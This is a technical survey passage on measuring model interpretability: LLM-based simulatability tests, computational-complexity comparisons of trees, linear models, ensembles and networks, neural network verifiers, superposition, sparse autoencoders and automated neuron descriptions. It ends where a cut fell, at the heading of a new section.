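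Baer and colleagues gave every group a heatmap, so we can't tell from their results how much a bad explanation helps or harms compared with none. The artificial rule was also far simpler than what a large network computes. If about half of the participants struggle with one rule even with a perfect explanation, the same kind of heatmap seems unlikely to be enough for people to follow a model with thousands of interacting rules.

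### Language models as substitutes for participants

Baer and colleagues write that researchers evaluate explanation methods mainly with computed scores and that user studies are comparatively rare, partly because they take time and money. The 1,000 participants in the comparison of trees, logistic regression and networks each received $3.50, or $3,500 in total, for answering questions about three models.

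A cheaper option is to replace the human participant with a large language model. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *ConSim* to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as a network that reads a short biography and predicts the person's profession. The language model is given a description of the task and some texts with the classifier's predictions, and in some versions also an explanation. It then predicts the classifier's output for new texts, which come without explanations because those could give away the answer. Its score is the share of its predictions that match the classifier's.

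The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of data sets, classifiers and explanation methods with GPT-4o-mini, for about $7. Two other language models ranked the explanation methods in a similar order. This shows that the procedure is consistent, but the researchers acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

When the language model was given the real class names, the explanations made no detectable difference to its score. It could label a biography that mentions teeth "dentist" without learning anything about the classifier. The researchers therefore replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations then improved the score.

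Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the work with other language models and found problems with both versions. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a language model that always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time. Yet given only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70% on several data sets.

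A language model that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also match 40% of its errors to reach 70%. It had seen none of the classifier's predictions, so it probably made those errors because ambiguous texts misled both. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed no such gain. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a language model has understood the classifier.

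Hiding the class names causes a different problem. The researchers created an "explanation" that contains only the name of the predicted class. If the classifier outputs "Class_0", for instance, the explanation is "surgeon". It provides no information about how the classifier works, but it reveals what the hidden label means, so the language model can solve the task from its general knowledge. This explanation scored higher than every real method they tested.

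These results come from language models with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason step by step. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be even better at solving the task without them. Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models, choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, testing on many of the classifier's errors, and always including the empty explanation for comparison.

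These automated tests can help an assessor discard useless explanations before paying participants. They are less suitable for comparing a tree with a network, because a language model and a loan officer find different things difficult. A language model that can run code could quickly compute the output of either the tree or the network, while the loan officer would have to work through the tree's diagram or the network's arithmetic.

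## Measuring how hard it is for a program to answer questions about the model

Unlike a loan officer, a program can run a network with 20,000 weights or an ensemble of 400 trees in a fraction of a second. Questions about many inputs at once are difficult for a program to answer. For example, if a rejected applicant asks for the smallest change that would have led to approval, the answer depends on how the model treats every application similar to theirs.

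A program could answer a question about the model by trying every possible input, but with 100 yes/no inputs, a computer that tried a billion of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years. With that many inputs, a program can answer in reasonable time only if the form of the model allows a shortcut.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define one class of models as more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it is an easier kind of computational problem for the first class. They wanted to know whether this measure agrees with the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

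### Four questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues consider models whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is "yes" or "no". The rule 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 4 is such a model. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1) the sum is 6, so the answer is "yes". A person could ask four things about this decision:

- **Minimum change.** How few inputs have to flip before the answer changes? Switching *a* to 0 lowers the sum to 3, so one flip is enough. Flipping any other single input leaves the answer at "yes".
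- **Checking a sufficient reason.** A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. The values *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 contribute 5 between them, so they are a sufficient reason. The value *a* = 1 is not sufficient alone, because the sum could be 3.
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** How few values can fix the output? Here the answer is two. Besides *a* and *b*, the pair *a* and *d* also works, since 3 + 1 = 4, so there can be several smallest reasons for one decision.
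- **Counting completions.** If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others give "yes"? With nothing fixed, 8 of the 16 inputs do. With *a* fixed at 1, it is 7 of 8.

Barceló and colleagues illustrate such questions with a journal that rejects papers automatically. The journal might tell an author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance (a minimum change), that it rejects any paper over 10 pages in a font smaller than 11 points (a sufficient reason), or that it accepts only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite it (a count).

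### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model. The class P contains the problems a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. If the time grows with the square of the size, doubling the size makes the program take four times as long.

NP contains yes/no problems where a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", even if finding that evidence might take extremely long. "Can two flips change the answer?" is in NP, because anyone given the right two flips can confirm them by running the model once. "Is this a sufficient reason?" is in the class coNP, where a program can quickly check the evidence for a "no". In this case, the evidence is a single completion with a different output.

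Finding the smallest sufficient reason can be even harder. Even after being given the right two values, one must check that no setting of the other values changes the output, which is itself a coNP problem. Such problems belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>. The class #P contains problems that involve counting solutions.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution and that complete problems for Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> and #P are even harder. But nobody has proved even that P and NP differ, so every comparison below depends on these beliefs.

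### Trees, linear models and networks

These are the results of Barceló and colleagues, with "fast" for problems in P:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Counting completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

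Strictly speaking, the column for trees describes free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may rejoin. In these diagrams, no path tests the same input twice. The linear model is a perceptron, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the networks consist of layers of ReLU units.

For a linear model, a program can take a shortcut by ranking the inputs by how much flipping each one would lower the sum. For (1, 1, 0, 1), flipping *a* would lower it by 3, *b* by 2 and *d* by 1, while flipping *c* would raise it. To find the minimum change, the program flips inputs from the top of the ranking until the sum drops below 4. Here, flipping *a* is enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it keeps values from the top of the ranking until the sum must be at least 4 whatever the other values are. Keeping *a* guarantees a sum of only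 3, but keeping *a* and *b* guarantees 5. With 100 inputs, the program only has to sort 100 numbers.

For a tree, the program goes through the end points. The tree that tests *a*, then *b*, *c* and *d*, has four end points marked "no". Each can be reached from (1, 1, 0, 1) by flipping a list of inputs, and the four lists are *a*; *a* and *b*; *b* and *d*; and *a*, *c* and *d*. The shortest list gives the minimum change. A sufficient reason must rule out all four end points, so it must contain at least one input from each list. The pair *a* and *b* does this, as does the pair *a* and *d*. Checking a proposed set against the lists is easy, but finding the smallest set that works can be very hard when there are thousands of lists. Counting the input combinations that give "yes" is also easy in a tree. The end point for *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 leaves two inputs untested, so it covers four combinations.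 The other three "yes" end points cover two, one and one, for a total of eight.

Neural networks have no such shortcut in general because they can represent any logical formula. If *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, then ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes logical "and", while 1 − *x* computes logical "not". Someone could therefore build a network that outputs 1 for exactly the solutions of a logic puzzle. A program that always found the minimum change quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

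The common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret holds against both trees and linear models on three of the four questions. On the fourth, counting, a network is harder than a tree but in the same complexity class as a linear model. Neither of the two simpler models is better than the other on every question.

These classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification to show that minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result covers only networks whose weights have few digits, and it rests on another unproved assumption.

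Some of the shortcuts for linear models also work for additive models. A program can find the lowest point of each curve separately and rank the variables by how far each could lower the total. Terms that combine two variables can make this method fail, because the best value of one variable then depends on the other. Two or three such terms would add little work for a bank whose model has twelve curves, but a model with hundreds of overlapping pairs could be hard to analyse.

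### Ensembles of trees and of linear models

Boosted trees are often a neural network's main competitor on tabular data, so comparing networks with tree ensembles is more useful to a bank than comparing them with a single tree. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) analysed ensembles that decide by a simple or weighted vote, including random forests and boosted trees. They proved some of their results and took others from earlier work.

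On all four questions, tree ensembles fall into the same complexity classes as neural networks, because each tree can check one condition of a logic puzzle and the vote can combine the checks. The problems remain just as hard when every tree has a small fixed size. This measure therefore gives a bank no reason to call its neural network more opaque than its 400 boosted trees.

Reducing the number of trees does help. Suppose an ensemble has three trees with 50 end points each. A program can pick one end point from each tree, check that their conditions are compatible and add up the votes. It can go through all 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 combinations in a moment. An ensemble of 25 trees with six end points each also has 150 end points, but it has 6<sup>25</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations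 matter. Their advice concerns explanations computed by a program, and a person may well find the shallow trees easier to read.

Linear models behave differently, because combining just two of them can make a question hard. Take the rules

3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 4 and 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* ≤ 4,

and a combined model that says "yes" only if both do. It says "yes" exactly when the sum is 4. With four weights, anyone can find the three inputs that achieve this. With 100 weights of thirty digits each, finding a selection that adds up to an exact target is a famous NP-complete problem called subset sum, and Bassan and colleagues base their proof for two linear models on it.

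| Question | A few trees | Many trees | Two linear models | One network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete | proved from five models | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Counting completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

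"A few" means a fixed number, and "fast" overstates the speed if that number is ten. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for a few trees because it is already hard for one. Bassan and colleagues prove that for linear models, this problem reaches the same complexity class as for a neural network once five models are combined. Several networks combined by a vote form a larger network, so combining them doesn't change the complexity class.

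The subset-sum argument works only if the weights have very many digits. If the weights are whole numbers below 1,000, then 100 of them can produce fewer than 100,000 different sums, and a program can list them all. Two linear models with rounded weights may therefore be much easier to analyse than the table suggests.

Bassan and colleagues also examined Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input variables by averaging what each variable adds over all possible orders of revealing the variables. If the variables are independent, a program can calculate these values quickly for a single tree, but not in general for the vote of a large ensemble. However, boosted trees add up a numerical score before they compare it with a threshold. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the separate Shapley values, so a program can explain the score one tree at a time, which is easier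 than explaining the final "yes" or "no".

### Redundant conditions in tree paths

People usually take the path through a decision tree as the reason for its answer. A path is always a sufficient reason, but some of its conditions may be unnecessary. Suppose the tree for the four-input rule tests *c* first. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), it finds *c* = 0, then *a* = 1, then *b* = 1, and answers "yes". The condition on *c* is unnecessary because *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 are enough for that answer. An applicant who reads the path could easily conclude that *c* contributed to the answer.

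This tree has seven tests, as many as the one that tests *a* first, so the redundancy doesn't come from the tree being needlessly large. Changing the order to test *a* first still leaves some redundancy, because the path for (1, 0, 0, 1) then has all four conditions, although *a* and *d* suffice.

For some functions, every decision tree has a path with redundant conditions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, consider the rule "at least one of *m* inputs is 1". In any tree for this rule, one path tests *m* − 1 inputs that are 0 before testing one that is 1. That last value is a sufficient reason on its own, so the other conditions are redundant. With 20 inputs, the reader would see 20 conditions where one is enough.

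Real trees also contain redundant paths. Izza and colleagues found them in most of the example trees they took from textbooks and surveys. In trees from recent algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, which classifies positions in noughts and crosses, has a path with five conditions, only two of which are necessary.

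Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, measured the share of unnecessary conditions on many public data sets. On the worst data sets, the average share reached about 60% for trees from a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable models, and about 50% for decision lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules. Many data sets also had cases with no unnecessary conditions. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, one path to a positive diagnosis has 19 conditions, and at least 10 of them are unnecessary.

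A program can easily trim a path by dropping one condition at a time and checking whether the tree could then reach a different answer. In the path above, it can drop *c* = 0 because every input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 gets a "yes". It has to keep *a* = 1 because (0, 1, 0, 1) gets a "no", and *b* = 1 because (1, 0, 0, 0) gets a "no". In the experiments, this kind of check took a small fraction of a second per case.

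Trimming produces a reason from which nothing more can be removed, but it may not be the smallest. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the values of *b*, *c* and *d* add up to 4, and dropping any one of them would allow a "no". This reason can't be trimmed, even though *a* and *b* alone would be enough. This is why trimming is fast while finding the smallest reason is NP-complete.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even models known as interpretable need a program to explain them. This follows only if an explanation must contain no redundant conditions, which is stricter than what most people require. A person who follows a decision tree path with three unnecessary conditions still gets the right output and a correct reason for it. The redundancy does harm when someone assumes that every condition on the path mattered. For example, an applicant might spend a year changing something that had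 no effect on the decision.

### What the classes leave out

Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of a model, so they can make an enormous model look easy to analyse. For example, minimum change is "fast" for a decision tree converted from a ReLU network, but that tree can be so large that a program would never finish reading it. A bank therefore can't tell from the table whether its own tree is easier to analyse than its own network. A tree with 15 tests that is accurate enough to replace a network with 20,000 weights is certainly easier to analyse, but a tree that needs ten billion tests may not be.

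The results also concern the hardest models in each class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the inputs would alter a decision list's answer. The three-rule list that matches the accuracy of the COMPAS score belongs to this class, yet anyone can find such a change in seconds. The one-unit network for the four-input rule is equally easy to analyse, although it belongs to the hardest class in the table. Networks aren't trained to encode logic puzzles, so trained networks may be much easier to analyse than the worst case, but the theory doesn't show how much easier. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which analyses models from decision trees to their ensembles, likewise warns against drawing immediate practical conclusions from such results.

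Counting shows how much can depend on details. It is #P-complete for linear models, but the proof relies on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can add the inputs one at a time and record how many ways there are to reach each sum. For the four-input rule, it ends with this:

| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

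The last four columns add up to 8, as they should. With 100 inputs and weights up to 1,000, the method takes about ten million additions instead of 10<sup>30</sup> trials. Barceló and colleagues proved that no similar method works for networks in general, even when their weights are small.

Random sampling may be enough for someone who accepts an approximate answer. A program can fill in the free inputs at random 10,000 times and record how often the model outputs "yes". The standard error is at most half a percentage point, whether the model is a tree, a linear model or a network. Sampling fails only when one of the answers is extremely rare. If one completion in 10<sup>20</sup> gives "yes", the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the program can't distinguish that share from zero. For linear models, fast methods can estimate even such tiny shares to within a chosen percentage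 of their true value, but under the usual assumptions no such methods exist for networks. This difference would matter to an engineer looking for a rare and dangerous failure, but probably not to a loan applicant.

A reason can also be shorter if it doesn't have to guarantee the answer. In the four-input rule, *a* = 1 gives "yes" for 87.5% of the combinations of the other three values, so someone who accepts 85% certainty needs only that one value. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding such probabilistic reasons is also computationally hard for tree ensembles and neural networks. A program can quickly check a proposed reason by sampling, but it still has to search through the possible sets of values.

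A more basic objection is that these four questions may not be the ones people want answered. A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, including a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years of credit history, so it may include conditions that matter only for people who don't exist. Counting completions also gives impossible applicants as much weight as real ones. None of the four questions would help an engineer find out why a network misses road signs at night.

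A program can also quickly find an answer that is useless to a person. For example, a sufficient reason for an image classification might consist of 3,000 pixel values. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability, and they say that their comparison depends on which questions one chooses. The comparison measures how opaque a model is to a program, which can differ from how opaque it is to a person. People in the worksheet experiment struggled with logistic regression, even though a program can quickly answer several of these questions about linear models.

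### How verification works

Since worst cases reveal little about trained models, an assessor also needs to know what existing tools can do. Formal verification means proving that a model has a stated property for every input in some range, or finding an input for which the property fails. The most common property is robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input alters the model's answer. Checking robustness is similar to checking a sufficient reason, except that the inputs can vary over a continuous range.

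The small network for loan applications from the discussion of converted trees can show the method. It takes an income *i* and a loan *l*, in tens of thousands of dollars, and calculates

score = ReLU(*i* − *l*) + ReLU(*i* + *l* − 4) − ReLU(2*l* − *i* − 1).

Suppose the bank approves every application with a positive score and wants to know whether it would approve everyone with an income between 3 and 5 who asks for a loan between 1 and 2.5. There are infinitely many such applications, so the verifier calculates limits on each unit's output. The first unit is at least 0.5, the second at least 0 and the third at most 1, so the score is at least −0.5. This doesn't settle the question, because there may be no single application that produces all three extremes.

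The verifier then splits the range at 2. For loans between 1 and 2, the first unit is at least 1 and the third is always 0, so the score is at least 1. For loans between 2 and 2.5, the first unit is at least 0.5, the second is at least 1 and the third is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. The score is positive in both parts, which proves that the bank would approve every application in the range.

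Two pieces were enough here, but each further split can double the number of pieces, and a large network may need more than any computer can process. Better tools calculate tighter limits and choose splits carefully. This reduces the number of pieces in practice, but in the worst case the number still doubles with each split.

### What current verifiers can settle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on common sets of problems. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to check and a time limit. Many of the limits were between 20 seconds and a few minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

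The 94% success rate is far better than the complexity classes might suggest, but it doesn't apply to arbitrary questions about arbitrary networks, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to suit a competition. Some removed the easy cases, while others kept properties that tools had a chance of settling. The largest network had 138 million parameters but accounted for only 18 problems, which ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel.

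The networks closest to language models were much smaller. The two vision transformers, which use the attention layers found in language models, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The text problems used small classifiers with 30 inputs. A language model had converted the sentences into numbers beforehand, and the verifiers did not examine that model. The competition therefore provides no evidence that anyone can verify a large language model in this way.

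Ladner and colleagues also describe a larger test of robustness on six image classifiers. α,β-CROWN was given 10,000 questions about each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or 5%. The rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks, even though all six had the same basic design and special training meant to make their robustness provable. That training reduces accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, four of the networks were right between 57% and 85% of the time, while ordinary networks can exceed 95%.

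One set of competition problems came from a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but a given property becomes harder to prove. Like padding a network with units that cancel out, this makes the network more opaque for reasons unrelated to the task.

The evidence on tree ensembles is similar. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the data set, and finds that they grow exponentially with model size. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, though the ensembles also differed in depth and number of trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) confirms that verifying ordinary ensembles becomes impractical as they grow. It also shows that restricting training can produce boosted trees that are easy to verify and about as accurate as the best ordinary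 ones. The restriction keeps the thresholds for each variable far apart in different trees, so a small change in one variable can't affect several trees at once.

None of these works tested a network and a tree ensemble with the same questions on the same task, so they can't show which is easier to verify. A bank could make this comparison with its own models. For each of several hundred real credit applications, it would ask whether changing income and debt by up to 5% could reverse the model's decision. It would run the best available tool for each model on the same computer with the same time limit, then compare the share of questions each tool settled.

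Average times can mislead in such a test. If a tool settles 95% of the questions in two seconds each and reaches a 1,000-second limit on the rest, its average is about 52 seconds, though no question took close to that time. The bank would learn more from the share of questions settled within one second, one minute and one hour.

The bank should also check the answers. It can easily confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, but there is no such quick test for a claim that no counterexample exists. In the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one tool gave 955 such answers.

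The choice of tool can matter more than the choice of model. On the competition's main track, the tools settled between 254 and 3,164 problems each, partly because some did not attempt every set. The second-place tool settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months, mostly by directing an AI coding assistant. A bank that used a weak verifier for its network and an excellent one for its boosted trees could easily mistake the difference between the tools for a difference between the models.

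## Scoring the readability of a network's parts

A verifier can prove that a network approves every loan application in some range without anyone knowing what any hidden unit responds to. But an engineer who wants to know why a network misses road signs at night has to examine its parts one at a time, which works if the parts make sense on their own. Researchers have several ways to score how readable the parts are, though some of these scores are nearly as high for networks that have learned nothing.

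### Why single units respond to unrelated things

The obvious parts to score are the units, also called neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The researchers found some neurons like this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Someone who has seen it respond to a hundred contracts will probably label it "legal text", which leaves out its responses to DNA and Hebrew.

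The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values, and the directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record whether a text mentions dogs, cars or taxes. It can use three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

dogs (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87), taxes (−0.5, −0.87).

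The layer adds up the arrows for whatever the text mentions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two neuron values by that feature's two numbers, adds the products and applies ReLU. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the general form as

*x* = *Wf* and *f*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*x* + *b*),

where *f* lists the features, the columns of *W* are the arrows and *b* is a constant, which is zero here.

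| Text mentions | Neuron values | Sums for dogs, cars, taxes | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cars | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dogs and cars | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the text mentions one thing, the overlap with the other two arrows is negative and ReLU removes it, so the next layer recovers the feature perfectly. When the text mentions two, the next layer recovers both at half strength. When it mentions all three, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as if the text had mentioned none of them. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own. The first, for example, rises for dogs and falls by the same amount for cars as for taxes.

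The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If three topics each appear independently in 1% of texts, about 0.03% of texts mention two or more of them, but that share rises to 50% if each topic appears in half of the texts. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, the networks stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

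Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Reading the features back is harder. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once, so ten times as many active features would need almost a hundred times the width.

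Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks. In 2026 some researchers argued that a neuron's triggers often look unrelated but are in fact connected. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" could extend to "diy" and from there to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In some layers, single neurons have no special status. Applying a random linear transformation to the activations and reversing it in the next layer's weights would change what each neuron responds to but leave the network's outputs the same. Elhage and colleagues say this is true of the main channel that carries activations through a language model, so a score for its individual neurons would mean little.

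### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. An encoder takes the activations *x* and calculates how strongly each feature on the list is present:

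*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>).

A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from these strengths:

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature strength, weighted by *λ*, which pushes most strengths to zero.

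A low loss doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses. In the three-arrow example with *λ* = 0.1, reconstructing a text about dogs and cars exactly from the two original arrows takes strengths of 1 and 1, which adds 0.2 to the loss. The sum of those arrows is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An autoencoder with room for a fourth arrow in that direction can rebuild the same activations with one strength of 1, which adds only 0.1. If dogs and cars often appear together, training will push the autoencoder towards a "dogs and cars" feature that wasn't among the original three.

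Real lists of features are much longer. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. That layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 of the features were active at once. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most and looks for what they share. Earlier work on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

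Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in real text. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is a problem for an engineer looking for the cause of a rare failure. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them.

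### Asking people which image activates a unit

A forced-choice test measures how well people can predict what a unit responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a version in which a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new images and picks the one that activates the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

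Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. There was reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret, since they have more units and may need less superposition. The researchers picked 84 random units per network and had about 30 people judge each one. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

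People answered correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. After correction for guessing, they knew the answer in about 60% of cases. Networks with more parameters or more training images did not score higher, and the newest designs scored slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

The 80% accuracy also makes the units look more readable than they are, because the two new images were the most extreme ones in the whole data set. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply, even though such images still activate the unit more than almost all others do. A polysemantic unit could produce this pattern if its strongest images all showed dogs while cars activated it moderately. Participants would learn "dogs" from the examples and not know that cars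 also activate the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried artificial images, which a program creates by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly. For every network, these helped people less than ordinary photographs did, and in the harder test they were almost useless.

### Replacing the people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that rates how similar two images look. Suppose the first new image has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.30. The second image scores 0.35 and 0.45, a difference of −0.10. The first difference is larger by 0.40, so the program picks the first image and converts the 0.40 into a probability of being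 right. The unit's score is this probability averaged over 20 pairs.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for the same units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. New participants did much better on the units it had rated easy than on those it had rated hard, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with old data.

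With this program, they scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks. Each network's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Units in wider layers tended to be more readable, which fits the idea of superposition. But in a first trial on vision networks, sparse autoencoders did not systematically improve readability over the original units.

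The researchers also scored the network ResNet-50 throughout its training. Its units scored above chance before training, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with complicated ones. If so, an engineer who chose the network with the most readable units could choose one that has learned very little.

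### Describing a feature and testing the description

For text models, researchers usually ask a language model to describe a unit's behaviour. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 first reads texts along with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation. It then simulates the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers compare these with the real ones.

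The score depends on the correlation between simulated and real activations. For example, a neuron might have activations of 0, 9, 0, 0 and 6 on the five words of "the bride met a lawyer". Given the description "words about weddings", a simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.79, which seems high even though the description misses the lawyer. Given the description "people in particular roles", the simulator might predict 10 for both nouns and 0 for the other words, which would raise the correlation to 0.97.

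OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people's explanations were better. High scores weren't reliable either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the top-scoring 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4 had rated as well explained. They found a precision of 0.64, so when an explanation implied that a neuron would be active, it was inactive more than a third of the time.

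Later methods replace the simulation with a yes/no task that takes less compute. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and had it write a description of the feature. A second copy used the description to classify 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, by whether they activated it. Average accuracy was 90% for one common type of autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

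These scores measure whether a language model can use a description, which may not be what an engineer cares about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes measuring a description's usefulness to people as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If engineers predict a network's output correctly 70% of the time with the descriptions and 62% without them, the descriptions improve accuracy by eight percentage points. The survey also proposes checking whether different people understand a description the same way, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two people agree on 90 of 100 texts. If each says "yes" to half the texts, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (90 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.8. If each says "yes" to only 10, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa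 is only about 0.44.

### The same test on an untrained network

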